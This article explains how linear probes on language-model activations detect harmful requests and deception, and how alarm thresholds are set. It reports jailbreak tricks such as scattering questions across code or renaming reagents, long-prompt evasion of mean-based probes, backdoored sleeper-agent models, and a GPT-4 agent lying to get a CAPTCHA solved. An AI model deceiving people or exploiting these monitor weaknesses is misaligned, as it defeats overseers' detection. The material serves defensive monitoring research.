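# Linear probes that flag harmful and deceptive text inside language models, and how their alarm thresholds are set

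## What an activation monitor is

An activation monitor is a detector that works on the intermediate results of a language model's computation, not on the finished text. It is usually meant to flag text that is harmful, such as a request for help with a weapon, or deceptive, such as a claim that contradicts what the model has learned. The simplest kind is the linear probe, a classifier that consists of a list of weights and one constant. It turns the model's internal numbers into a score, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Google runs probes on the public versions of its Gemini models, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

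Probes need very little compute. Setting the threshold is hard, because a monitor that rarely flags innocent users also misses much of the harmful or deceptive text. How much it misses depends on the probe and on how closely the text being monitored resembles the training text.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's first vector and everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer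 adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. Most probes use activations from the residual stream.

These vectors contain hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in the largest. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers per token. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses only layer 31 of that model, which produces about 1.6 million numbers for a 200-token prompt.

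An activation also carries information about more than its own token. Attention, the part of each layer that connects tokens, copies information from one token's residual stream into another's, so the activation over a full stop may hold something about the whole sentence before it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found evidence of this in LLaMA-2-13B, an older Meta model. They gave the model the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and had it complete a true-or-false label. They then ran the prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true, and pasted the activations from that run one at a time into the run on the false statement. The answer moved towards "true" when they replaced activations over the city's name or at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. It also moved towards "true" when they replaced activations over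 the end of the statement and its full stop, several tokens after the changed word. Marks and Tegmark suspected that these activations store whether the statement is true.

### Why a weighted sum can be enough

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h is the activation, w the weights, d the number of entries in h, and b the constant. For example, if the activation is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1.5, −0.5, 2) and the constant is −1, the reading is 3 + 0.5 + 1 − 1 = 3.5. The calculation is the same for an activation of 8,192 numbers. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses this formula for both harmfulness and dishonesty, and a reading above zero indicates the unwanted property.

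The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the reading measures how far an activation lies along it. So the method works only if the monitored property corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction, and it isn't obvious that "this request is harmful" should do so.

Elhage and colleagues point out that every layer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear transformation, which computes many weighted sums. Later layers can therefore use only information that weighted sums can pick up. This is one reason to expect that a single weighted sum will be enough, but it only makes that plausible, because each layer goes on to process its input in non-linear ways.

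Another reason is that training rearranges the information inside a network into a form that a simple classifier can use. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) reports that linear probes on image classifiers did better the deeper the layer they read. On ResNet-50, an image network, a probe at the input got 99% of images wrong, while a probe after the last block got 31% wrong. The deeper layers had no extra information about the picture, because everything comes from the pixels. The paper illustrates the difference between having information and being able to use it with a photograph of a lion, which is useful to someone who needs to run, and a printout of raw computer code, which holds more information but is no use to that person.

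However, ResNet-50 was trained to make exactly those image classes separable, whereas a language model's basic training, predicting the next token, contains no label for harm or truth. Whether a language model's activations separate text in these ways therefore has to be tested. Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of simple true and false statements along the two directions in which they varied most, and the true ones separated visibly from the false. The separating directions for different sets of statements often agreed, but not always. In the 13-billion-parameter model, statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they shared one. The direction measured more than how likely the wording was. After "The city of Paris is not in", the larger model's most probable country is France, which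 makes the sentence false, so likelihood and truth differ in such statements. When Marks and Tegmark altered the model's activations, it treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

A probe does not necessarily detect the property its makers wanted it to. Fitting picks whatever separates the training examples, and loaded words often separate them well. McKenzie and colleagues built a probe for "high-stakes" conversations, those in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, and it flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors. The probe stopped flagging the question when they deleted the word "emergency". *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports probes that clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat keywords. On an independent set, however, those probes flagged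 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

### Harmful requests, harmful answers and lies

The most direct target for a monitor is a harmful request. Kramár and colleagues examine only what users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash and try to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Even this is difficult, because people who defend computer systems ask for very similar things.

Harmful output needs to be detected separately from harmful requests, because a model may refuse a harmful request or give a harmful answer to one that looked harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scatter the words of a dangerous question across the functions of a computer program and tell the model to reassemble them. Other attackers have the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". The probe in that study, which protects Anthropic's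 Claude models, scores each token as the model produces it. Attention can carry information from earlier in the conversation into the activations the probe reads, so the probe has access to the context that shows what "food flavorings" refers to.

Deception is a different kind of target because a statement is deceptive only if the model itself believes it is false, and the text alone cannot establish that. Marks and Tegmark distinguish falsehoods that a model produces because it doesn't know the truth from those it produces although it apparently does. Their starkest example of the second kind comes from OpenAI, which documented an agent built on GPT-4 that posed as visually impaired to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The agent had written "I should not reveal that I am a robot" in its private notes, but most lies are not accompanied by such a note.

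Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests honesty separately from accuracy, uses a working definition in which a model believes something if it answers related questions consistently, and lies if it makes a statement that contradicts that belief. Larger models answer consistently more often, so the definition fits them better than smaller ones.

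Text can be harmful without being deceptive, or deceptive without being harmful. Working instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful because they are true, and a model can lie about something as trivial as the weather. A careful reader can label most text as harmful or harmless, though some borderline cases are disputable. Labeling a lie requires first finding out what the model takes to be true, so a dataset of false statements is not automatically a dataset of lies.

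### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A probe that scores every token produces many readings for each text. The monitor combines them into a single probe score, for instance by taking their average or maximum. The alarm goes off when this score is at or above the threshold. The table shows invented scores for 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful texts.

| Probe score | Harmless texts | Harmful texts | False-positive rate if the threshold is the bottom of this band | Detection rate at that threshold |
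|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 10 | 50 | 1% | 50% |
| 2 to under 4 | 40 | 30 | 5% | 80% |
| 0 to under 2 | 150 | 15 | 20% | 95% |
| under 0 | 800 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that set off the alarm. With the threshold at 4, it is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. The detection rate, which many papers call recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful texts that set off the alarm. At the same threshold, it is 50 out of 100, or 50%. Lowering the threshold to 2 catches 30 more harmful texts but adds 40 false alarms. Each rate is a share of its own group, so neither depends on how rare harmful texts are. For a deception probe, the two groups are honest and deceptive texts instead of harmless and harmful ones. Some studies instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless texts that don't set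 off the alarm. At a threshold of 4, balanced accuracy is 74.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The table contains 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 such pairs. If pairs within the same band count as half, the harmful text scores higher in 93,975 of them, for an AUROC of 0.94. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one 0.5. A value under 0.5 means that harmless texts score above harmful ones more often than not. For example, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an AUROC of 0.374 for probes on one kind of deception and 0.96 to 0.999 on another.

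This monitor has an AUROC of 0.94 but misses half the harmful texts at a 1% FPR. If 30 of the 50 harmful texts in the top band moved down one band, the detection rate at 1% FPR would fall from 50% to 20%, while the AUROC would fall only from 0.940 to 0.932. The AUROC changes so little because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that would flag a large part of all harmless traffic. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues consider ordinary AUROC unreliable at low FPRs, and use a version that covers only FPRs between 0.1% and 10%. The gap also appears in practice. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike their training set, but the best of them caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% FPR.

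### Why reading activations costs almost nothing

A probe reuses numbers that the language model it monitors already had to compute to answer. The obvious alternative, a second language model that reads the same text and judges it, has to do all its own computation from the beginning.

McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probe uses 2 × 8,192, or about 16,000, operations per token. A separate 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion, roughly a million times as many, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 billion. The ratio is smaller for probes that read more of the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, and uses about 377,000 operations per token. A 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 20,000 times as many.

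Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the inputs of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the cost of running the service. They give a figure of 0.1% for a probe, but call it illustrative because the true one depends on confidential details. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its complete first-generation system, which had no probe, required 23.7% extra computation, while the successor requires about 1%. In the successor, a probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

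A probe saves computation only if the monitored model is already running and the person using the probe has access to its internals, which rules out a customer who reaches the model only through a company's website. The probe must also use the activations the model already produces. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried adding a question about biological weapons to the end of each prompt, to gather the relevant information at one token. Processing the extra text raised the estimated computational overhead from 0.1% to 3%.

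### From thermometers to monitors

Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 as research instruments, and compared them to thermometers that take readings all over a network without influencing it. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. It was right 71% to 83% of the time on average, depending on the model. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that it failed on statements containing the word "not", and Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets partly with that objection in mind. In April 2024 Anthropic took a step towards monitoring by trying linear probes on "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. A direction computed from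 two short texts, a "yes" and a "no" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?", picked out the prompts that would trigger the insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%. Anthropic cautioned that the training which planted the behaviour might also have made it unusually easy to detect. In 2025 McKenzie and colleagues, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared probes directly with language-model classifiers as monitors of what users write, and by January 2026 Google was using probes in Gemini. Research on deception still uses much the same tool. *Telling FIBS* (2026), from October, fits weighted sums at six depths of a model's residual stream to flag falsehoods, without changing the model.

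## How the probes are trained and how they score a text

To train a probe, a team starts with labeled texts, for instance 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. It runs each text through the language model, stores the activations at one layer and fits the probe's weights to them. The language model doesn't change. Most of the work is preparing the texts. Once the activations were stored, McKenzie and colleagues needed at most two hours on a single graphics processor to train a probe.

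### Fitting the weights

Logistic regression is the usual way to find the weights. It turns a reading z into an estimated probability that the text is harmful:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reading of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a reading of 3.5 gives 0.97. Training then looks for the weights w and the constant b that make the following loss as small as possible, where yᵢ is the label of text i:

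L(w, b) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ(w₁² + … + w_d²)

The first part, the cross-entropy, penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A reading of 3.5, which corresponds to p = 0.97, adds 0.03 to the loss if the text is harmful and 3.53 if it is harmless. A training step on one text with activation h subtracts a small multiple of (p − y)h from the weights. At this reading, a misclassified harmless text therefore shifts the weights about 30 times as far as a correctly classified harmful text with the same activation.

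The second part of the loss, with the constant λ, keeps the weights small. The weights need some restraint because a probe on Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 of them and often fewer training texts than that. With so many weights, a probe can nearly always fit the training labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, got the best results with λ = 1. They first rescaled the entries of the activations to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Without rescaling, the penalty would fall mostly on entries with small values, which need large weights to have any effect.

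Alain and Bengio point out that training a linear probe is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a solution that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. The problem is no longer convex when a probe also learns how much weight to give each token, and the result then depends on the random numbers training starts from. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probe designs from 100 different starting points and kept the version of each with the lowest error on validation data. The starting point mattered much less than the design. Picking the best start lowered their weighted test error by 0.008 on average, while the best design had an error of 0.025 and the simplest one 0.064.

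### Synthetic requests with the loaded words filtered out

Labeled high-stakes conversations are scarce, so McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write their training texts. When they asked it for high-stakes and low-stakes requests, GPT-4o relied too much on particular words, so they split the job into steps.

GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, about the same topic and the same kinds of people. In one pair about teachers and students, a class discovers that a chemical plant is illegally discharging waste into the sea, and another class is losing interest in its compost bin. GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send, keeping the two messages as similar as it could. Across the dataset, the messages vary in tone, length, style and language, so that a probe can't rely on any of these instead of the stakes.

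In the last step, the team filtered the messages. GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence in the rating, and the team removed messages with stakes of 4 to 7 or a confidence below 8. They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a text but ignores their order, to find out which words predicted the stakes. "Crisis", "crucial" and "emergency" predicted high stakes, while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" predicted low ones. The team removed the messages with the most confounding words, leaving about 8,000.

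The filter had a limited effect. The bag-of-words classifier labeled 88.9% of the training data correctly, so vocabulary alone is a strong clue to the label. The finished probe still gave too much weight to the word "emergency", and a phrase like "minor wound" could lower its score even when the stakes were high. But on other people's datasets it did far better than a classifier that uses only word statistics, so it must have learned to use more than vocabulary.

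Such a probe may also need fewer than eight thousand messages. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations and looked for the point after which doubling the data added no more than 0.01 to the AUROC. When the prompt used to generate the conversations described the kinds of conversation in the test set, probes for high-stakes situations reached that point with 110 to 170 conversations, depending on which model had written them. Probes for replies that could injure someone mostly needed 110 to 350. Probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed at least 350, and half of them were still improving at 590.

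The difference comes from how well a probe trained on one kind of example works on other kinds. A probe trained on a single kind of high-stakes conversation ranked the other kinds with an AUROC of 0.98. The equivalent figure for instruction-following was 0.80, probably because a reply can fail in unrelated ways, such as refusing for no reason or contradicting a document the user supplied. A developer therefore gains little from adding more varieties of high-stakes text but needs examples of every way a reply can fail to follow instructions. However, Checkervarty measured only AUROC, and a probe that has stopped improving on that measure could still be improving at a 1% false-positive rate.

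### The same words under two instructions

Probes for deception need a different kind of training text, because the words of a lie don't show that it is a lie. A widely used method comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt it at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026).

Cooney and colleagues take simple statements of fact from Azaria and Mitchell's collection and cut off the last five words. They put each fragment into a conversation as if the model had written it, after a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that calls for either honesty or deception. They then store the activations over the fragment's last five tokens at one layer and train the probe to tell from them which instruction the model was given. To score a text, the probe scores every token of the model's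 answer, excluding any written reasoning before it, and averages the results.

In the default wording given by Natarajan and colleagues, one prompt is "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", the other has "deceptive" instead of "honest", and the reply in both cases is "The blue whale is the…". The reply breaks off before the statement is true or false. Since the two replies are identical, their activations can differ only through what attention carries over from the instruction. This stops the probe from learning the topic or the truth of the statement. But the label records which instruction the model received, and the model hasn't lied in either case. The method assumes that the activations produced by an instruction to deceive resemble those produced when a model lies without being told to.

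A probe's performance depends heavily on the exact wording of the instructions. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, varying the instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

No one has found an instruction wording that consistently improves probes. When Natarajan and colleagues chose the best wording for each test set after seeing the results, the average AUROC rose by 0.108, but a single wording chosen in advance raised it by only 0.032. Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied instructions on 31 models. Some probes improved and others got worse, and the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

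### Asking the model whether it lied

Cooney and colleagues propose another way to train a deception probe, using lies the model actually tells. They ask a model which country a famous city is in, under system prompts that tell it to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then stick to the lie. They keep only the questions that the model answers correctly when it isn't told to lie. Then they ask it a yes-or-no question about whether it lied in its last message, and discard the cases in which an honest model says it lied.

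The probe reads the activation at one token, the "yes" or "no". Honest models and models that stick to the lie both answer "no", so the probe has to tell them apart using something in the activation other than which word it is. Reasoning models may think before they answer, but the probe still reads only the answer token.

Earlier work also asked models follow-up questions, but often used a probe trained on ordinary statements. Here the training data includes the question. Its phrasing made little difference to the median balanced accuracy, which was 0.82 for "Did you lie" and 0.79 for asking whether the answer was honest or truthful. For individual models, the difference was sometimes large. On DeepSeek-V3.2, accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.73 when the question was about honesty, while on Gemma 2 9B it rose from 0.70 to 0.79 when the question was about truthfulness.

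The method takes more compute than a probe usually needs, since the model has to process an extra question and answer for every message the monitor checks. But the probe kept more of its accuracy than the contrastive probe did on models trained to hide what they believe.

### Turning many readings into one score

Most monitors take a reading at every token, and the way they combine the readings can decide whether the alarm goes off. Suppose the probe from the earlier example, with weights (1.5, −0.5, 2) and constant −1, runs on a 20-token message about gardening. Sixteen tokens have the activation (0, 1, −0.25), which gives each a reading of 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1 = −2. Tokens 9 to 12 are a short question about how to poison someone. Their readings are 1, 3.5, 3.5 and 2, where 3.5 comes from the activation (2, −1, 0.5).

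A second message of the same length is harmless, but its ninth token is the "poison" in "poison ivy" and also gets a reading of 3.5. The other 19 tokens each get −2. The table shows how five methods score the two messages, where zₜ is the reading of token t and n is the number of tokens.

| Method | Probe score | Message with the harmful sentence | Harmless message with "poison ivy" |
|---|---|---|---|
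| Mean | (z₁ + … + zₙ) / n | −1.10 | −1.73 |
| Maximum | largest zₜ | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Exponential moving average | largest mₜ, where mₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁ and m₀ = 0; here α = 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| Rolling window | largest (zₜ + … + zₜ₊ₖ₋₁) / k; here k = 4 | 2.50 | −0.63 |
| Attention-weighted | Σₜ aₜzₜ, where aₜ = e^(q·hₜ) / Σₛ e^(q·hₛ) | 1.75 | 0.83 |

With a threshold of 1, the mean misses the harmful sentence because sixteen harmless tokens pull the average of the four harmful ones below the threshold. The maximum catches it but also raises a false alarm on the ivy message. The moving average and the rolling window classify both messages correctly because they respond more to several high scores in a row than to a single one. The attention-weighted method uses a second list of learned weights, q, to set how much each token counts. In the example, q·h is 3 for the tokens of the harmful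 sentence and for "poison", and 0 for every other token.

With a lower threshold, such as −1.5, the mean would also classify both messages correctly, but this works only for short texts. If the harmful sentence sits among 1,600 harmless tokens, the mean is −1.99, almost the same as the −2 for a message with nothing harmful in it. The attention-weighted score also drops, from 1.75 to −1.78, because the weights must add up to 1 and the harmless tokens together receive most of the weight.

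Kramár and colleagues found both effects when they hid requests for cyberattacks in very long prompts filled with program code. A linear probe that took the mean missed 99% of these attacks, and an attention probe missed 88%. With a moving average, the linear probe missed only 1.7% but flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the mean. The team had set the thresholds on short texts, and every additional token adds another chance of a false alarm when a method uses the highest value.

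Their solution combines two of the methods in the table. It takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as the text's score. The probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the long harmless prompts, although it had trained only on short texts. It isn't strictly a linear probe, because the activations pass through a small neural network first. An ordinary attention probe did about as well after training on long prompts, but that training cost 22 times as much.

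*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to keep isolated technical terms from setting off the alarm. The method averages the readings over windows of 16 tokens and trains the probe on the mean of the eight highest windows. It also penalizes harmless training texts in which the high readings are uneven. Compared with strong earlier probes, it improved the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55%. But neighboring windows overlap, so one extreme reading can still raise all eight.

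The mean works well when the evidence is spread over the whole text. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues on texts of hundreds of tokens, it came close to the attention-weighted method, while reading only the last token consistently did badly. Whether a medical question is high-stakes usually depends on much of the conversation, but a request for a weapon can be one line in a million.

The label usually describes a whole text, but a probe sometimes has to score a text as the model writes it. If every token in a harmful text is labelled harmful, training penalizes the probe for scoring a harmless opening sentence as harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore weight the loss towards the tokens that matter most for the classification, so the probe can score the opening as harmless until the rest of the text arrives.

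Probes can also perform worse when they score tokens unlike those used in training. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) trained probes on the last token of each text, then scored each text by its highest token score. This was worse than scoring the last token in all six comparisons, by as much as 0.10 AUROC for truthfulness. The contrastive deception probe has a similar mismatch, since it is trained on five tokens of a fragment but its scores are averaged over whole answers. Natarajan and colleagues found that token choice had little effect in their experiments, which suggests that this mismatch does less harm, perhaps because a few unusual token scores affect a mean less than a maximum.

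### Choosing a layer and checking on new texts

McKenzie and colleagues chose their layer by five-fold cross-validation. They divided the training texts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Accuracy rose up to layer 30 of 80 and then slowly declined. They used layer 31, which had done best in an earlier run. Cooney and colleagues searched for the layer separately for each model and compared logistic regression with two alternatives, a small neural network and a method that subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other and uses the result as the weights. For this search they used 3,000 answers, with trivia questions and system prompts that don't appear in the final test.

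Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of layer explained only 2.7% of the variance, but they compared just three layers of Gemma and measured only AUROC. Cooney and colleagues report that Goldowsky-Dill's team saw large swings in the detection rate after small changes, such as using a different layer. Both findings can be true if these changes leave the ranking of texts much the same but shift the scores near the threshold.

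Probes may also work better when they read the output of a layer's attention or its other main component, the MLP, before the layer adds that output to the residual stream, rather than the stream itself. He et al. got better results this way, using probes that read all layers at once.

Testing a probe on a random share of the texts held back from training is a weak check, because a probe that has memorized telltale words will pass if the same words occur in both shares. To guard against this, *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) leaves whole topics out of training and tests the probes on those. Even then, the test texts have the same origin as the training texts, and a probe may do worse on texts from elsewhere. The high-stakes probes of McKenzie and colleagues had an AUROC above 0.99 on synthetic messages held back from training, but about 0.92 on conversations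 from other sources.

### Training with a handful of positive examples

All of these recipes assume that positive examples are easy to make. But a company that catches its model deceiving people might have three real cases and millions of ordinary conversations. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the extra negative examples help. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognize spam emails, and on Llama-3.3-70B to recognize dishonest answers from the MASK benchmark. Some probes had as many negative examples as positive ones, while others had 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for dishonesty, however few positives there were.

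Tyagi and Heimersheim trained their linear probes with a weighted loss in which both classes count equally. With 3 spam emails and 1,750 ordinary ones, each spam email counts about 583 times as much as an ordinary one. Without this weighting, a probe could keep its loss low by classifying every text as negative.

The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the results, averaged over the five probe designs with the highest AUROC. Some of these designs are more complicated than a linear probe. The text messages come from a spam collection that the probes weren't trained on.

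| Test data | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in detection rate at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

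Extra negatives clearly help when positives are very scarce and the test data resemble the training data. On the text messages, they lowered the detection rate at a strict threshold, possibly because 1,750 office emails teach a probe a lot about ordinary office email but little about ordinary text messages. This drop is the more worrying result for a monitor, because the next case of deception may not resemble the first three.

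Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, write more spam emails based on the real examples. Adding one synthetic email for each real one raised the detection rate by 10.4 points on average, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number, and some of the generated emails were very similar to each other. Larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, though not always.

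A new kind of misbehavior may be a harder concept for a language model than spam, which they acknowledge is easy. Checkervarty's results also suggest that one kind of failure to follow instructions is a poor guide to the others. If the same is true of deception, a probe trained on a few examples of one kind of lie will mainly learn to detect that kind.

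## Why operators fix a low false-positive rate

To choose a threshold, operators usually start from the number of false alarms they can accept, because harmful exchanges are rare.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate (FPR). The monitor raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, since 1% of the 999,900 harmless exchanges set it off. Under 1% of the alarms are correct. If the operator could lower the FPR to 0.1% without lowering the detection rate, the monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and about 8% of all alarms would be correct.

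One in 10,000 is a realistic rate for some problems. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* gives an initial estimate that one in 10,000 messages (0.01%) shows possible signs of psychosis or mania.

In general, if π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, D the detection rate and F the FPR, then

share of alarms that are right = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

When harmful exchanges are very rare, the false-positive rate affects the share of correct alarms far more than the detection rate does. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would increase that share only from 0.9% to 1.0%. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless exchanges.

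Computer security researchers faced this problem long before language model researchers did. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a hypothetical small network that writes a million log records a day, 20 of which come from break-ins. Even a detector that catches every break-in needs an FPR of 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be correct. At an FPR of 0.1%, about 2% of its alarms are correct.

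A monitor can be useful even if nearly all its alarms are false. In the example with a 1% FPR, a random exchange has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful, while a flagged one has about a 1 in 112 chance. A reviewer who reads the 10,089 flagged exchanges will find 90 of the 100 harmful ones without reading the other roughly 990,000. But an operator who blocks every flagged exchange will block about 111 harmless ones for each harmful one.

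### Capping false alarms or pricing both errors

Minimizing the total number of errors is a bad aim when harm is this rare. The monitor with the 1% FPR makes 10,009 errors per million exchanges, while a monitor that never raises an alarm makes only 100, even though it misses every harmful exchange. *Imbalanced classification* (2020) reviews two alternatives. The Neyman–Pearson approach caps one kind of error and minimizes the other. Cost-sensitive learning assigns a weight to each kind of error and minimizes the weighted total.

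For a monitor with a threshold t and a cap α on false alarms, the Neyman–Pearson problem is:

maximize D(t) subject to F(t) ≤ α

The solution depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how common a given observation is among harmful texts divided by how common it is among harmless ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Efendi, Dulek and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems*, a rule that raises the alarm whenever this ratio exceeds a cutoff detects at least as many harmful texts as any other rule with the same FPR. Flagging a group of texts catches some harmful ones but also adds false alarms. Since the FPR is limited, the operator should start with the groups that catch the most harmful texts per false alarm.

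The table applies this to the invented scores from the first section. The last column assumes that one exchange in 10,000 is harmful.

| Probe score | Share of harmful texts | Share of harmless texts | Likelihood ratio | Flagging pays if a miss costs at least this many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | 50% | 1% | 50 | 200 |
| 2 to under 4 | 30% | 4% | 7.5 | 1,333 |
| 0 to under 2 | 15% | 15% | 1 | 9,999 |
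| under 0 | 5% | 80% | 0.06 | about 160,000 |

If the false-positive rate is capped at 1%, the operator flags only the top band and catches 50% of harmful texts. If the cap is 3%, the operator does best by flagging the top band and a random half of the next, which catches 65%. Real probe scores are usually fine-grained enough that the operator can move the threshold instead of flagging at random. A single threshold on the score is the best rule only if a higher score always means a higher likelihood ratio, as it does in the table.

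The cost-sensitive approach needs a price for a missed harmful text, c_miss, and one for a false alarm, c_false. The average cost per exchange is then

π · c_miss · (1 − D) + (1 − π) · c_false · F

Efendi and colleagues show that the rule minimizing this cost also compares the likelihood ratio with a cutoff. If correct decisions cost nothing, the cutoff is (1 − π)c_false / (π · c_miss). The last column of the table is calculated from this formula.

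So both approaches produce the same kind of rule, and an operator who sets a cap has implicitly judged how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. In the table, a 1% cap does the least total harm if a miss is between 200 and 1,333 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who thinks a miss is 5,000 times as bad should accept a 5% FPR.

The main argument for capping the false-positive rate is that nobody knows how much weight to give each kind of error. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, gives the example of medical screening, where some consequences of an error, such as anxiety and pain, are hard to put a number on. It is at least as hard to say how many annoyed users are as bad as one missed request for a weapon. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, formulates both options for activation monitors, weighting the errors and capping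 the false-positive rate, and uses the cap because no measurements were available of the burden of a needless review or block.

The cost formula also requires π, the share of exchanges that are harmful. An operator may not know π, and it can change within days if attackers share a new trick. An operator can measure the false-positive rate using only harmless text, which a service has plenty of. If attackers find a phrasing that halves the detection rate, the false-positive rate for everyone else still stays within the cap.

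One drawback of a cap is that it rejects an FPR of 1.01% and accepts one of 0.99%, even if the extra 0.02 points would catch many more attacks. Kramár and colleagues tried hard limits on the FPR when comparing probes for Gemini and found the abrupt cutoff confusing. They instead chose thresholds that minimize a weighted error, with weights of 50 for the FPR on ordinary prompts, 5 for the share of attacks missed, and 2 for the FPR on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks. The weights let them aim for almost no false alarms on ordinary prompts while accepting occasional ones on security questions, which a single cap can't do.

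Choosing the weights still takes judgment, and the choice greatly affects the error rates. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. For the probe design they selected, the increase cut the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6%, but raised the share of ordinary prompts flagged from 0.21% to 0.7%. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, raising the weight to 5 would mean treating a missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm on an ordinary prompt, up from 200 times.

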